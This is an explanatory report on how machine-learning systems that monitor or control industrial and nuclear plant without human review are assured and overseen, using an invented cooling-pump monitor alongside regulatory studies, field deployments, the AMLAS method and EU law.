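# Machine-learning systems that monitor industrial plant and act without human review: what assurance and oversight they require

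## What an unreviewed decision is

Industrial plants have long used instruments that watch a process and act when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Newer systems use machine learning to learn from past data what healthy operation looks like, then apply the result to live readings from sensors or cameras. Some only inform the people who run the plant. Others move valves or start and stop machines around the clock, without a person checking each output first. Plant owners and regulators then have to decide what evidence is enough to trust such a system, and how people can stay in charge of equipment when they see only a small part of what its software does.

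An *unreviewed decision* is a system output that takes effect, or lets the plant carry on unchanged, before any person has checked it. A very large number of these decisions leave the plant unchanged, and they are easy to overlook.

### From sensor reading to action

In an invented example, a pump supplies cooling water to a plant, and a second pump is on standby. Keeping the water flowing is a *safety function*, meaning something the plant must do to prevent or limit harm. A learned monitor assesses the running pump once a minute, making 525,600 decisions a year, and is allowed to switch to the standby pump without human approval. The running pump develops about two faults a year. As a backup, a separate low-flow trip, a conventional device with no learned part, shuts down the cooled equipment if the flow falls below a fixed value.

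Every minute, software gathers the latest sensor readings, such as flow, pressure and vibration, and passes them to a trained model. The model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit past data. It returns a score, which rises as the readings look less like those of a healthy pump. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system switches to the standby pump. Otherwise it does nothing.

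Engineers choose the threshold, and the one they choose is called the system's *operating point*. A low threshold catches more faults but produces more *false alarms*, in which the system reports or acts on a fault that is not there. A high threshold produces more *missed detections*, in which the system does not respond to a fault that is present.

The *AI component* is the trained model alone. The *whole system* is the model together with its sensors, limits, plant and people. The consultancy Adelard makes much the same distinction in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator. The study rests the case for using AI mainly on the whole system, because Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the component alone.

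A model can acquire its internal numbers in several ways. In *supervised learning*, people label each training example with the right answer, such as "healthy" or "worn bearing" for a stretch of readings. *Unsupervised learning* uses no labels; the computer finds the usual pattern in the readings, and the score measures how far new readings are from that pattern. *Reinforcement learning* suits control better than diagnosis. The computer tries out actions, usually on a simulator, and adjusts the model to favour those that produce the highest values of a reward function that the engineers have written.

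Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps*, built a pump monitor that combines two of these methods. They work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and took all their data from a reactor training simulator. The monitor used seven readings: reactor power, plus the flow and two seal pressures of each of two pumps. The first model was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short window of readings and then rebuilds it. The team trained it only on normal full-power running, about four hours in total, so it rebuilds normal windows well and abnormal ones badly, and the size of the error is the score. A second, supervised model then identified the fault. For each of six malfunctions, the team ran 500 labelled one-minute simulations, with severities from 0.1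 to 50 per cent.

On hour-long test runs with those six malfunctions, the two models performed well at noticing the onset and naming the cause. The team then tried a malfunction outside the original set, a leaking heat-exchanger tube, and both models performed worse. The seven readings did not carry enough information to characterise the leak. An anomaly detector can in principle flag a fault that nobody has labelled, but only if the fault disturbs something the sensors measure.

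The pump monitor in the invented example uses a *static model*, which does not change after training. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting to the data it receives in operation. This helps when conditions change slowly, but it also means that the model no longer behaves as it did when engineers tested it. Adelard points out that assuring such a system would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. It considers this infeasible in most cases and assumes static models for most of its analysis.

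### What counts as review

Whether a person has reviewed a decision depends on when they look at it and what happens if nobody does. The pump example illustrates the main arrangements for review.

| Arrangement | At the pump | Does a person check before the output takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A screen shows the score and the vibration trend; the operator draws the conclusion | Yes, for anything the operator does as a result |
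| Advice that a person must accept | The system recommends a changeover; nothing moves until the operator confirms | Yes |
| Action open to veto | The system announces a changeover and carries it out after a minute unless the operator cancels | Only if somebody looks in time |
| Action checked later by sample | The system changes over at once; engineers examine a fraction of past decisions each month | No |

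A veto is hard to classify because the changeover goes ahead whether the operator has read the notice and accepted it or is busy with another alarm. The decision has been reviewed only in the first case. The same arrangement can therefore provide review on a quiet shift but not on a night with many alarms, when errors are likely to do the most harm. A plant that wants to count its veto as review needs evidence that operators read the notice within the minute. Advice has a milder form of the same weakness, since an operator who confirms every recommendation out of habit is no longer checking much.

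In *sample review*, people check a chosen fraction of past decisions. This can show how often the system has been wrong and help engineers correct it, but it cannot undo a changeover that has already happened.

Adelard grades systems along another line, by how much authority the AI has. It proposes four levels of autonomy, the first two under the heading "no action" and the others under "action":

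- Information. The system supplies facts or insight that may support operators in their own decisions.
- Advice. The system suggests actions, and operators must review the suggestions and actively accept any that they want carried out.
- Limited control. The system takes simple actions of limited scope without authorisation, such as moving a single actuator or changing a setting up to a predetermined limit. Adelard expects some oversight from an operator who can intervene or veto.
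- Full autonomy. The system plans complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, probably with little human oversight.

The pump monitor falls under limited control. Its only action is to change over, and engineers can list how that can go wrong: the system changes over when it should not, or fails to when it should. Adelard thinks such a list is achievable at this level, but warns that predicting *when* the component will fail remains hard. It doubts that anyone could list all the possible sequences of actions at full autonomy, let alone identify the safe ones, and recommends that work on assurance methods address the levels up to limited control first.

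Adelard offers its levels as illustrations and accepts that a real system may show features of more than one. The levels help in judging how much harm a system could do, which affects how much assurance a regulator will want, but they do not show whether anybody has checked a given output. Under limited control, operators may review every changeover or none. A system at the advice level can still make unreviewed decisions, even though it cannot move anything.

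### When the monitor stays silent

Human review remains incomplete even if the plant's owner takes away the monitor's authority to switch pumps and leaves it only an alarm. A person then answers every alarm and decides what to do, but hardly anyone examines the periods without alarms. The same gap exists in Adelard's own example of advice, a security camera whose software highlights a person in the picture, because operators respond to the highlights and hardly anyone examines the footage without them.

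The argument that these silent minutes are unreviewed decisions has four premises.

1. Each minute the monitor produces one of two outputs, "alarm" or "no alarm".
2. After "no alarm" the pump keeps running and nobody goes to look at it, so the output has let the plant carry on unchanged.
3. Nobody checks the readings behind a "no alarm" before it has that effect.
4. An output that lets the plant carry on unchanged before any person has checked it is an unreviewed decision.

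Every minute in which the monitor raises no alarm is therefore an unreviewed decision. Even a monitor that raised ten alarms a day, enough to be a nuisance to everyone, would stay silent for about 522,000 of the year's 525,600 minutes.

The last premise only applies the definition, which is broad so that it covers missed detections, where the monitor stays silent. If the definition covered only alarms and actions, a plant could claim that people reviewed every decision of a monitor that had missed both of the year's faults. Silent errors are also harder to notice, because an operator can check a false alarm against a pressure gauge but has no prompt to read the gauge when an alarm is missing. Adelard lists the omission of critical information among the failures of systems that only inform, and judges that omissions can be substantially harder to identify than plainly incorrect output.

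Silence counts as an output, as the first premise requires, because the learned monitor performs the same calculation every minute and the software compares each score with the threshold, whatever the result. It could log every one of these results. The objection that silence is no output at all, just as a smoke detector does not "decide" each minute that the house is not on fire, overlooks this calculation. Silence means either that the score was below the threshold or, worse, that the monitor has stopped working. Operators in the control room cannot tell which unless the system also sends a regular signal that it is running.

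How far the second premise holds depends on the plant. If technicians still walk the same rounds and take the same readings as before the monitor was installed, the pump would have kept running without the monitor too, so a missed alarm changes little. Once the owner cuts the rounds, or operators stop glancing at the gauges because the screen is quiet, the plant relies on the monitor for checks that people used to make.

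A more serious objection to the third premise is that plants inspect their equipment on a schedule, which seems to count as review of everything the monitor has passed as healthy since the last inspection. But if a technician examines the pump every 30 days, up to 43,200 silences have already taken effect by the time of the visit, so the check comes too late under the definition. The technician also examines the state of the pump on that day, not the readings and score behind any particular output, so finding a healthy pump on day 30 does not prove that the monitor was right on day 12.

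The objection still has force as a point about risk. If faults in this pump take three months to grow from first symptom to failure, a 30-day inspection should find nearly all of them whatever the monitor does, and a wrong silence does little harm. But if a bearing fails four days after the first symptom, a fault that begins at a random moment has only about a 13 per cent chance of being inspected before the bearing fails. For the rest, the plant depends on the monitor and, if the monitor misses the fault, on the low-flow trip. Inspection limits how long a wrong silence can last, but whether that limit is short enough depends on how fast the faults develop.

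An owner may also count the same inspection twice. Villarreal and colleagues present learned monitoring as a possible support for in-service testing, the programme of tests that American codes require for certain reactor components, and note that the codes may allow new technology to help meet those requirements. Using monitoring this way may well be sensible, but an owner who uses the monitor to justify testing less often can no longer cite the tests at their old frequency as the review of the monitor.

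### Where such systems run today

The best-documented case of learned control in a working chemical plant is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and belongs to ENEOS Materials, formerly the elastomers business of JSR. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not worked. The control company Yokogawa applied a reinforcement-learning method it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

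The project passed through several of the arrangements above, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which covers a 2026 talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura. Engineers first trained the model on a simulator they had built from plant data. For six months operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted, which is advice in Adelard's sense. The model began moving the valves itself only after that. Rule-based limits constrained it, the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop unsafe operation) stayed active, and operators could switch it off at any time.

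Direct control ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. At their old rate, the operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of valve adjustments in that time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators telephoned several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. In practice the operators had a veto, and although they were watching and uneasy, they let the system continue.

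The field test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. In March 2023 the two companies announced the system's formal adoption, which Yokogawa (2023) described as the world's first for reinforcement learning that directly controls a plant. By the time of Sakura's talk, the system had been in routine use for more than four years, and he said there had been no model-related problems.

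These claims come from the companies themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The best-known figure, a 40 per cent cut in steam, compares the AI with manual control and refers to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, not to the plant's whole consumption. The accounts also appear to conflict on whether the model changed. According to the 2023 announcement, one benefit was that the same model could stay in use after modifications made during a shutdown. According to Yokogawa's later account, a new and more stable version entered service after the shutdown of early 2022. These statements may both be true of different shutdowns or different changes. The discrepancy matters for assurance because the four years of operation may not all be evidence about one fixed model.

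A good record in control also does not carry over directly to fault detection. When a controller sets a valve badly, the level in the column shows it, so each week of running tests the model many times. The pump monitor has only two faults a year to detect. If faults arrive independently, a 35-day trial has about a four in five chance of containing no fault, in which case even a monitor that could never raise an alarm would pass.

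Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger installation. In October 2025 it announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the engineers again started on a simulator, extended control section by section, and left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact. Preliminary results show 10 to 15 per cent less use of amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and steam, and about 5 per cent less use of power. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reported that the system was still under detailed evaluation at the end of that month. Several agents acting together on one process unit go beyond Adelard's single actuator, but the interlocks keep them well short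 of full autonomy as Adelard describes it.

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, is at an earlier stage. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that the company has completed a proof of concept with Honeywell in live production at Ruwais. The gains it lists, such as 20 per cent less downtime, are potential, and Borouge has not yet decided how far to extend the technology.

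At other chemical producers, a person reviews the model's output before anything in the plant is adjusted. Evonik's C4 chemicals business, Evonik Oxeno, uses models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium that recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review these before making changes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* cites an average 6 per cent fall in daily steam use in one distillation process after operators received a model-based dashboard in late 2024. The company is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, which would let the same models act on the plant instead of advising operators. In Singapore, Evonik and Imubit (2026) have begun an "open-loop" pilot, in which the software's output goes to operators and engineers, not to the equipment. They will review the results before deciding on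 any later deployment.

AI is used even more cautiously at nuclear plants. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that any use of AI at nuclear power plants was then confined to applications unrelated to safety. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) still reports only limited examples in operation, particularly where AI would support safety-related functions. Research is much further along than use. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025) traces applications back to the 1990s, but observes that most were tailored to specific, detailed scenarios.

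Regulators have nevertheless begun to practise assessing AI for real-time monitoring. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators, plant licensees and technologists together to debate a mock safety case for a representative AI application that detects anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants saw significant potential value in the application but thought its technical justification was an unsolved problem. ONR's own project, which examined two uses of supervised learning on camera images, found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing British regulation. One of its stated aims is to move gradually from applications with low autonomy and little safety significance towards useful ones with more of both.

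## How regulators and standards decide how much assurance is needed

*Assurance* is the work of building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It covers analysis of what could go wrong, tests, independent checks and records of how engineers built the system. This work takes time and money, and a monitor that can at worst start a pump needlessly needs less of it than one whose failure could leave equipment without cooling. Regulators must decide how much assurance to require, and owners must show that they have met the requirement.

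### The assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In British nuclear practice, engineers commonly build it from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the monitor detects at least nine in ten developing pump faults". The evidence might be a test in which the monitor caught 190 of 200 simulated faults. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and in this example it must show that the simulated faults resemble those that develop in real pumps. An inspector who doubts the resemblance can accept the test results and still reject the claim.

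A large claim depends on smaller ones. The top claim for the pump monitor might be that the cooled equipment stays safe while the monitor switches pumps without review. To support it, the owner would have to claim that a needless changeover does no harm, that the monitor detects most faults in time, that the low-flow trip works when the monitor has missed a fault, and that the trip and the monitor use separate flow sensors. The last claim has nothing to do with machine learning, but if it is false, one faulty sensor could cause both to fail.

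According to Adelard, the British civil nuclear sector normally justifies a computer-based system in two parts. *Production excellence* means showing that the developers followed good practice at every step from specification to commissioning. *Independent confidence-building measures* are a separate, thorough assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose. A learned model weakens both parts, because developers have no settled good practice to follow and independent assessors can do little with the trained model except test it from outside. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion study for ONR, suggests that more finely divided claims, arguments and evidence might replace the two-part scheme for AI.

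### Goal-setting regulation and ALARP

*Prescriptive* regulation specifies what an owner must do, such as testing a trip every three months, while *goal-setting* regulation specifies what the owner must achieve and leaves the method open. British nuclear safety law is largely goal-setting. ONR considers this an advantage for AI, because detailed rules take time to mature and a new technology can arrive before they are ready.

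The drawback of this freedom is that the owner cannot look up what will be enough. Inspectors often use established good practice to judge whether an owner has met a goal, but ONR accepts that good practice for AI in the nuclear sector is still emerging and has not yet had extensive use or regulatory scrutiny. An owner may therefore have to argue from first principles that an unusual pump monitor is adequate, whereas the owner of a conventional trip could cite a standard.

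The main goal of British safety law is to keep risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Under the usual reading, which goes back to the 1949 Court of Appeal case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an owner must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Some risks are too high to tolerate however difficult or expensive they are to reduce, so an owner must show both that the remaining risk is tolerable and that no further reasonable measure would lower it.

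Adelard illustrates why tolerable risk is not enough. If hard limits make every possible output of an AI component harmless, the risk is tolerable, but it would be equally tolerable if a random number generator replaced the model. To satisfy ALARP, the owner must also show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. For the pump, the obvious alternative is an alarm with a fixed vibration limit. If that alarm would catch the same faults just as early, the owner has no safety reason to install a learned monitor.

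Adelard sets out three claims that an owner can make about a hazard from an AI component:

- The plant can tolerate the failure, because a wrong output does not lead to a hazard in the wider system.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system, or people, prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but using it prevents or reduces more serious risks.

One case can combine these claims. A needless changeover is tolerable as long as the standby pump is healthy. A missed fault must be covered by the second claim, which relies on the low-flow trip. The third claim is the hardest to prove because it requires comparing the risks with and without the AI, and ONR notes that owners often have little real-world data for this.

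ONR wants the comparison to cover the system's whole life. It accepts that a new technology may temporarily increase uncertainty, provided the risk stays tolerable and ALARP throughout, and suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation. The pump's owner could keep the technicians' inspection rounds going until the monitor has its own operating record.

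### Grading by autonomy and consequence

ALARP sets the standard but does not identify which systems deserve an inspector's closest attention, so regulators and their advisers have proposed grading schemes. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by Lee, White and colleagues at the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, sorts AI systems by how much autonomy the AI has and how much its failure would matter.

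| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI decides, with human supervision or little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three, such as a tool that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |
| Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |

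The practical difference between regions three and four is whether people have time to verify an output before anyone acts on it. In region three they do, so the plant needs a robust process for verification. In region four, verification may be technically possible but too slow, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to deal with its failures.

Lee and White give an example of how an owner can put a system in the wrong row. An AI tool analyses maintenance records from a reactor's turbine and recommends dropping some jobs. Less maintenance may cause more spurious turbine trips, each followed by a reactor trip, and every reactor trip requires the protection systems to act. An owner could overlook this and judge the tool harmless because the turbine is not a safety system, so an owner has to follow the consequences beyond the machine that the AI deals with.

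The pump monitor belongs in the right-hand column because it changes pumps before anyone checks its output. Its row depends on whether the low-flow trip is reliable. If it is, a missed fault ends in a safe shutdown and lost production, which suggests region two. If not, the same fault could leave the equipment uncooled, and the monitor moves to region four. The turbine example applies even in region two, because every fault the monitor misses may require the trip to act.

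The three regulators use the grid as one way to think about risk and do not claim that the grid can measure it. They also state in their disclaimer that the paper does not represent requirements or guidance.

Adelard's route map develops the scheme further with two tables. The first assigns a relative level of risk to each of its four levels of autonomy. Information and advice are rated low, limited control medium and full autonomy high. But Adelard warns that a system that only informs or advises could still pose a high risk if it might mislead operators in a critical decision. The pump monitor has limited control, so it is rated medium.

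The second table combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with the chance that anyone will notice it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if conventional monitoring equipment would easily catch it or a person would find it obvious, so that somebody would probably notice it immediately or soon after. It is undetectable if finding it would take in-depth analysis, or if the output is plausible but wrong. Such a failure is likely to go unnoticed until it causes problems in other parts of the plant.

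At the pump, a needless changeover counts as detectable because operators see the standby pump start, but nothing alerts them to a missed fault, so it counts as undetectable. If the low-flow trip keeps the effect on safety minor, the needless changeover is graded low and the missed fault medium. An owner who considered only the failures that operators report would grade the monitor low and plan too little assurance. Without the trip, the effect would be significant and the grades would rise to medium and high.

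An owner can lower the grade by making failures easier to detect. A separate vibration alarm with a fixed limit would reveal some of the faults that the monitor misses. It would help least with faults that never push the vibration past the limit, which may be the ones the owner bought a learned monitor to catch.

Adelard left the frequency of failure out of the second table because it can be very hard to estimate for an AI component, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Lee and White state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Because the table omits frequency, systems with the same grade can carry quite different risks.

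The pump example shows how much the risk can differ between two monitors that are both graded medium. Suppose that any fault the monitor misses eventually reduces the flow enough that the trip is needed. With two faults a year, the trip is needed once in five years on average if the monitor misses one fault in ten, and once a year if it misses half. The trip has its own *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. If that probability is one in 100, the equipment loses its protection about once in 500 years with the better monitor and once in 100 years with the worse one. The grade is a guide to how much assurance work to do, so the owner still has to estimate the risk separately.

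Adelard's longer plan includes its advice to begin with systems that have at most limited control before tackling full autonomy. The plan starts with systems that have minimal effect on safety, such as those that predict when parts need maintenance. Next are safety-related systems that conventional limits and checks can contain, such as an AI trip function with a conventional backup, which is similar to the pump monitor. Systems that are difficult to check but have a safe state to fall back on are harder, and tightly constrained safety-critical systems are the hardest. Adelard thinks AI may never be feasible in some safety-critical applications.

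Adelard expects AI to be first accepted in low-integrity applications within a phase of one to five years, and in critical systems within a phase of three to ten years. It judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the initial research phase. Starting with limited control makes sense because inspectors and owners can gain experience where mistakes can be contained, but the evidence from one stage will only partly carry over to the next. For example, years of good pump changeovers would provide little evidence about a system that plans sequences of actions across a whole plant.

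### The ONR sandbox of 2025–26

ONR has tested part of this reasoning on real proposals. In a *regulatory sandbox*, regulators and companies work through how they could assure a new technology before anyone applies for permission to use it. ONR ran one on AI from September 2025 to March 2026, using money from a government fund. The participants included the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and four companies: Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. When it announced the results, ONR said that more than 20 people from ten organisations had taken part.

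The companies brought proposals for inspecting weld radiographs and for characterising nuclear waste. For each, the participants first held two-hour online workshops on what the companies wanted and what evidence they might need. They then refined the problem and drafted an assurance case in half-day sessions. Finally, they met in person for day-long sessions to work on the most important parts of the case and compare the AI with conventional solutions. Because the cases were mock-ups, everyone could discuss weaknesses without a licensing decision at stake.

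ONR organised the mock cases around three claims, which apply to the pump monitor just as well:

- The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined. The owner has stated which faults the monitor must detect, how early, and how many needless changeovers the plant can accept.
- The system meets the requirements initially. Before the monitor may switch pumps, tests on suitable data show that it detects those faults in time.
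- The system meets the requirements in the future. The monitor still detects them after a sensor has aged or a contractor has replaced the pump.

The third claim is especially important for a learned system. The plant changes around a static model, so evidence that was sound at commissioning can lose its value even if nobody changes the software.

ONR found nothing fundamental in the proposals that would be incompatible with British regulation, but it attached conditions to that finding. Whether either use can meet its safety requirements will depend on the detailed design, where the company uses it and how much assurance it receives. In some of the cases, the AI played only a small part in the overall operation, and later steps partly compensated for its errors. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own framework of evidence, in proportion to the system's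 role and its contribution to risk. Moving a system to another use requires a fresh assessment, even when the new task looks similar.

The discussions also raised a problem with suppliers. The plant's owner remains legally accountable even when a contractor builds the AI, so the owner has to understand how the system can fail. ONR notes that the necessary skills are currently limited in the nuclear sector, and that intellectual property can make it harder for suppliers to provide evidence about their components or training data. This could undermine an assurance case at its weakest point, because an owner who has never seen the training data would struggle to argue that they represent its own pump.

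ONR's disclaimer limits how far an owner can rely on the sandbox findings. They are based on discussions of two applications and the limited information then available, the project partners had little time to comment, and the report is not a formal regulatory position. A separate regulatory team will assess any real application, so taking part in the sandbox does not give a company advance approval.

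ONR's finding seems to be in tension with Adelard's doubt that anyone can build enough confidence in the AI component itself. Adelard argues that, for all but the simplest applications, the difficulties of defining and testing the expected behaviour are effectively insurmountable with current technology. It also considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software.

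The two positions are compatible because ONR considered proposed uses within a regulatory framework, while Adelard considered the trained model by itself. An unreliable part can be acceptable in a plant if the rest of the system limits the harm. Adelard agrees, and thinks AI could be justified wherever it removes more risk than it adds. ONR acknowledges that research has so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but reports early indications that suitable system designs may make some applications demonstrably safe.

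ONR's and Adelard's positions could still diverge later. As ONR moves towards more ambitious uses, the surrounding system may be less able to absorb errors, and Adelard's doubt matters more when an assurance case relies more on the model. Both positions allow a pump monitor backed by an independent low-flow trip, but neither would accept the monitor's good performance as a reason to remove the trip.

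### AMLAS, a method for the learned component

Even when the wider system carries most of the safety argument, the owner needs an orderly case for the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a method for building one. They developed it at the University of York, and ONR held a session on it for the sandbox participants. The method has six stages, shown here as they might apply to the pump monitor:

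1. *Safety assurance scoping.* The team describes the plant, the monitor's task and the hazards to which it could contribute. One of these is a bearing fault that goes unnoticed until the pump fails.
2. *Safety requirements elicitation.* The team turns the hazard into something measurable, such as the share of bearing faults that the model must detect at least a day before failure.
3. *Data management.* Engineers specify, collect and check the data, and keep the data for final verification apart from those for training.
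4. *Model learning.* They train candidate models, record their choices and select one that meets the requirements in development tests.
5. *Model verification.* Testers check the selected model against the requirements on data that the developers did not use.
6. *Model deployment.* Engineers install the model with the real sensors and pump controls and check that the whole still meets its safety requirements.

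Each stage produces evidence for a matching part of the assurance case. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's introduction to the method, describes the safety case patterns that come with it. A pattern is an outline argument in which the team fills in its own claims and evidence. Gaps, such as an empty space for "evidence that the data cover every operating condition", are then easier to spot.

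AMLAS does not determine how good the monitor has to be. That figure, used in the second stage, comes from the analysis of the whole plant, and a team that sets it too low can complete all six stages and still have an inadequate monitor. The fifth stage also relies heavily on testing, which is what Adelard doubts most. AMLAS does give the owner a safety case that an inspector can follow and challenge step by step.

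### What the law requires, and what standards advise

Most of the documents discussed so far are not binding. At a British nuclear site, the binding duties come from health and safety law and the site licence, and an owner uses standards and guidance to show that it has met those duties. Adelard judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to rely on as the basis for assessing a system in service.

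Lee and White suggest that, in the meantime, the owner should start from the existing standards for similar equipment, identify where they do not fit AI, and find another way to control the risk in each gap. For a machine-learning aid in a control room, the owner would start from the standards for control rooms and for safety software. Conventional equipment can control the risk in many of the gaps, and the ordinary standards apply to it in full.

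Outside the nuclear sector, the usual starting point is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It assigns each safety function one of four *safety integrity levels*. For a function that is seldom needed, the lowest level corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between one in ten and one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Established methods can show that the low-flow trip meets such a level, but they can't do so for the learned monitor because nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of how often it fails.

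ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses the combination of AI and functional safety. It classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety methods can cover them, and uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. As a technical report it contains no requirements, so the standards bodies started work on a successor, TS 22440, to supply them. An owner should confirm which edition is current before citing either document or IEC 61508.

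In December 2025, American and Australian cyber security agencies, with partners in several other countries, also published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, check that each use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe measures. The principles create no legal duty of their own.

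European Union law is more prescriptive. The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which in its corrected text applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions through machine learning. That wording clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but whether it covers a static model is open to argument.

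The EU AI Act goes further by treating AI safety components in certain critical infrastructure as *high-risk*. Their suppliers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber security. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

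Whether the pump monitor would be high-risk depends first on where the pump is. The Act's list of critical infrastructure covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list could cover a cooling pump at a power station, or at a data centre that counts as critical digital infrastructure. It does not include ordinary chemical plants, even those that hold dangerous substances.

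The monitor must also be a *safety component*. The Act defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The monitor helps to perform a safety function by changing pumps to keep the cooling water flowing. The Act's introductory text adds that safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure or people, but are not necessary for the system to function. The monitor meets that condition too, because the pump would run without it. One of the text's examples, a system for monitoring water pressure, is very similar to the pump monitor.

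The monitor at a power station is probably a safety component. The owner's best counter-argument is that the low-flow trip provides the protection and the monitor only avoids lost production. This is plausible if the assurance case gives the monitor no credit for safety, but hard to maintain if the same owner tells the safety regulator that the monitor reduces risk by catching faults before the trip has to act.

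## Stating what the system must do

An owner ordering a pump monitor might specify that it must "detect abnormal vibration", but no test result could show that a monitor had failed to meet this requirement. A model would meet it even if it reacted to every lorry passing the pump house, or reacted only ten seconds before the bearing seized. A requirement helps with assurance only if the owner and an inspector, given the same evidence, would agree on whether the monitor has met it. ONR warns that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point, which makes it difficult even to identify failures.

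### From hazard to requirement

The owner derives the requirement from the plant, before anybody chooses a model. For the pump, the derivation has four steps:

1. *Hazard.* The cooled equipment overheats because the cooling water has stopped.
2. *Safety function.* Enough water keeps flowing for as long as the equipment is running.
3. *Duty of the whole system.* The pumps, sensors, monitor, trip and staff together keep the flow above a fixed value or shut the equipment down before it overheats. Suppose the owner can justify a failure of this duty once in 500 years on average.
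4. *Duty of the AI component.* The model recognises developing pump faults early enough for a changeover, in a large enough share of cases.

The share in the last step follows from the figures for the rest of the plant. If the trip fails on one demand in 100, the earlier arithmetic allows one fault in ten to get past the monitor and the changeover equipment. This allowance has to cover every failure between the bearing and a running standby pump, including dead sensors and stuck valves. The owner might give half of it to the equipment and half to the model, which must then recognise at least 19 faults in 20.

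If a supplier finds 19 in 20 too difficult and offers 15 in 20 instead, the trip would have to be nearly three times as reliable to keep the plant within its target, assuming the same allowance for the equipment.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use AMLAS to work through a similar derivation for a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. They begin with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The number of signs that the car meets over that distance then gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The car's speed and brakes determine how far away it must recognise a sign. The team arrives at three requirements for the component that detects signs:

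- It finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements would apply to any technology. The team then translates them into a *performance* requirement that developers can check for a learned model, which must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. A *robustness* requirement adds that the model must keep that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when a sign is damaged or half hidden. The pump monitor would similarly have to recognise 19 faults in 20 at both summer and winter water temperatures, and with ordinary sensor noise.

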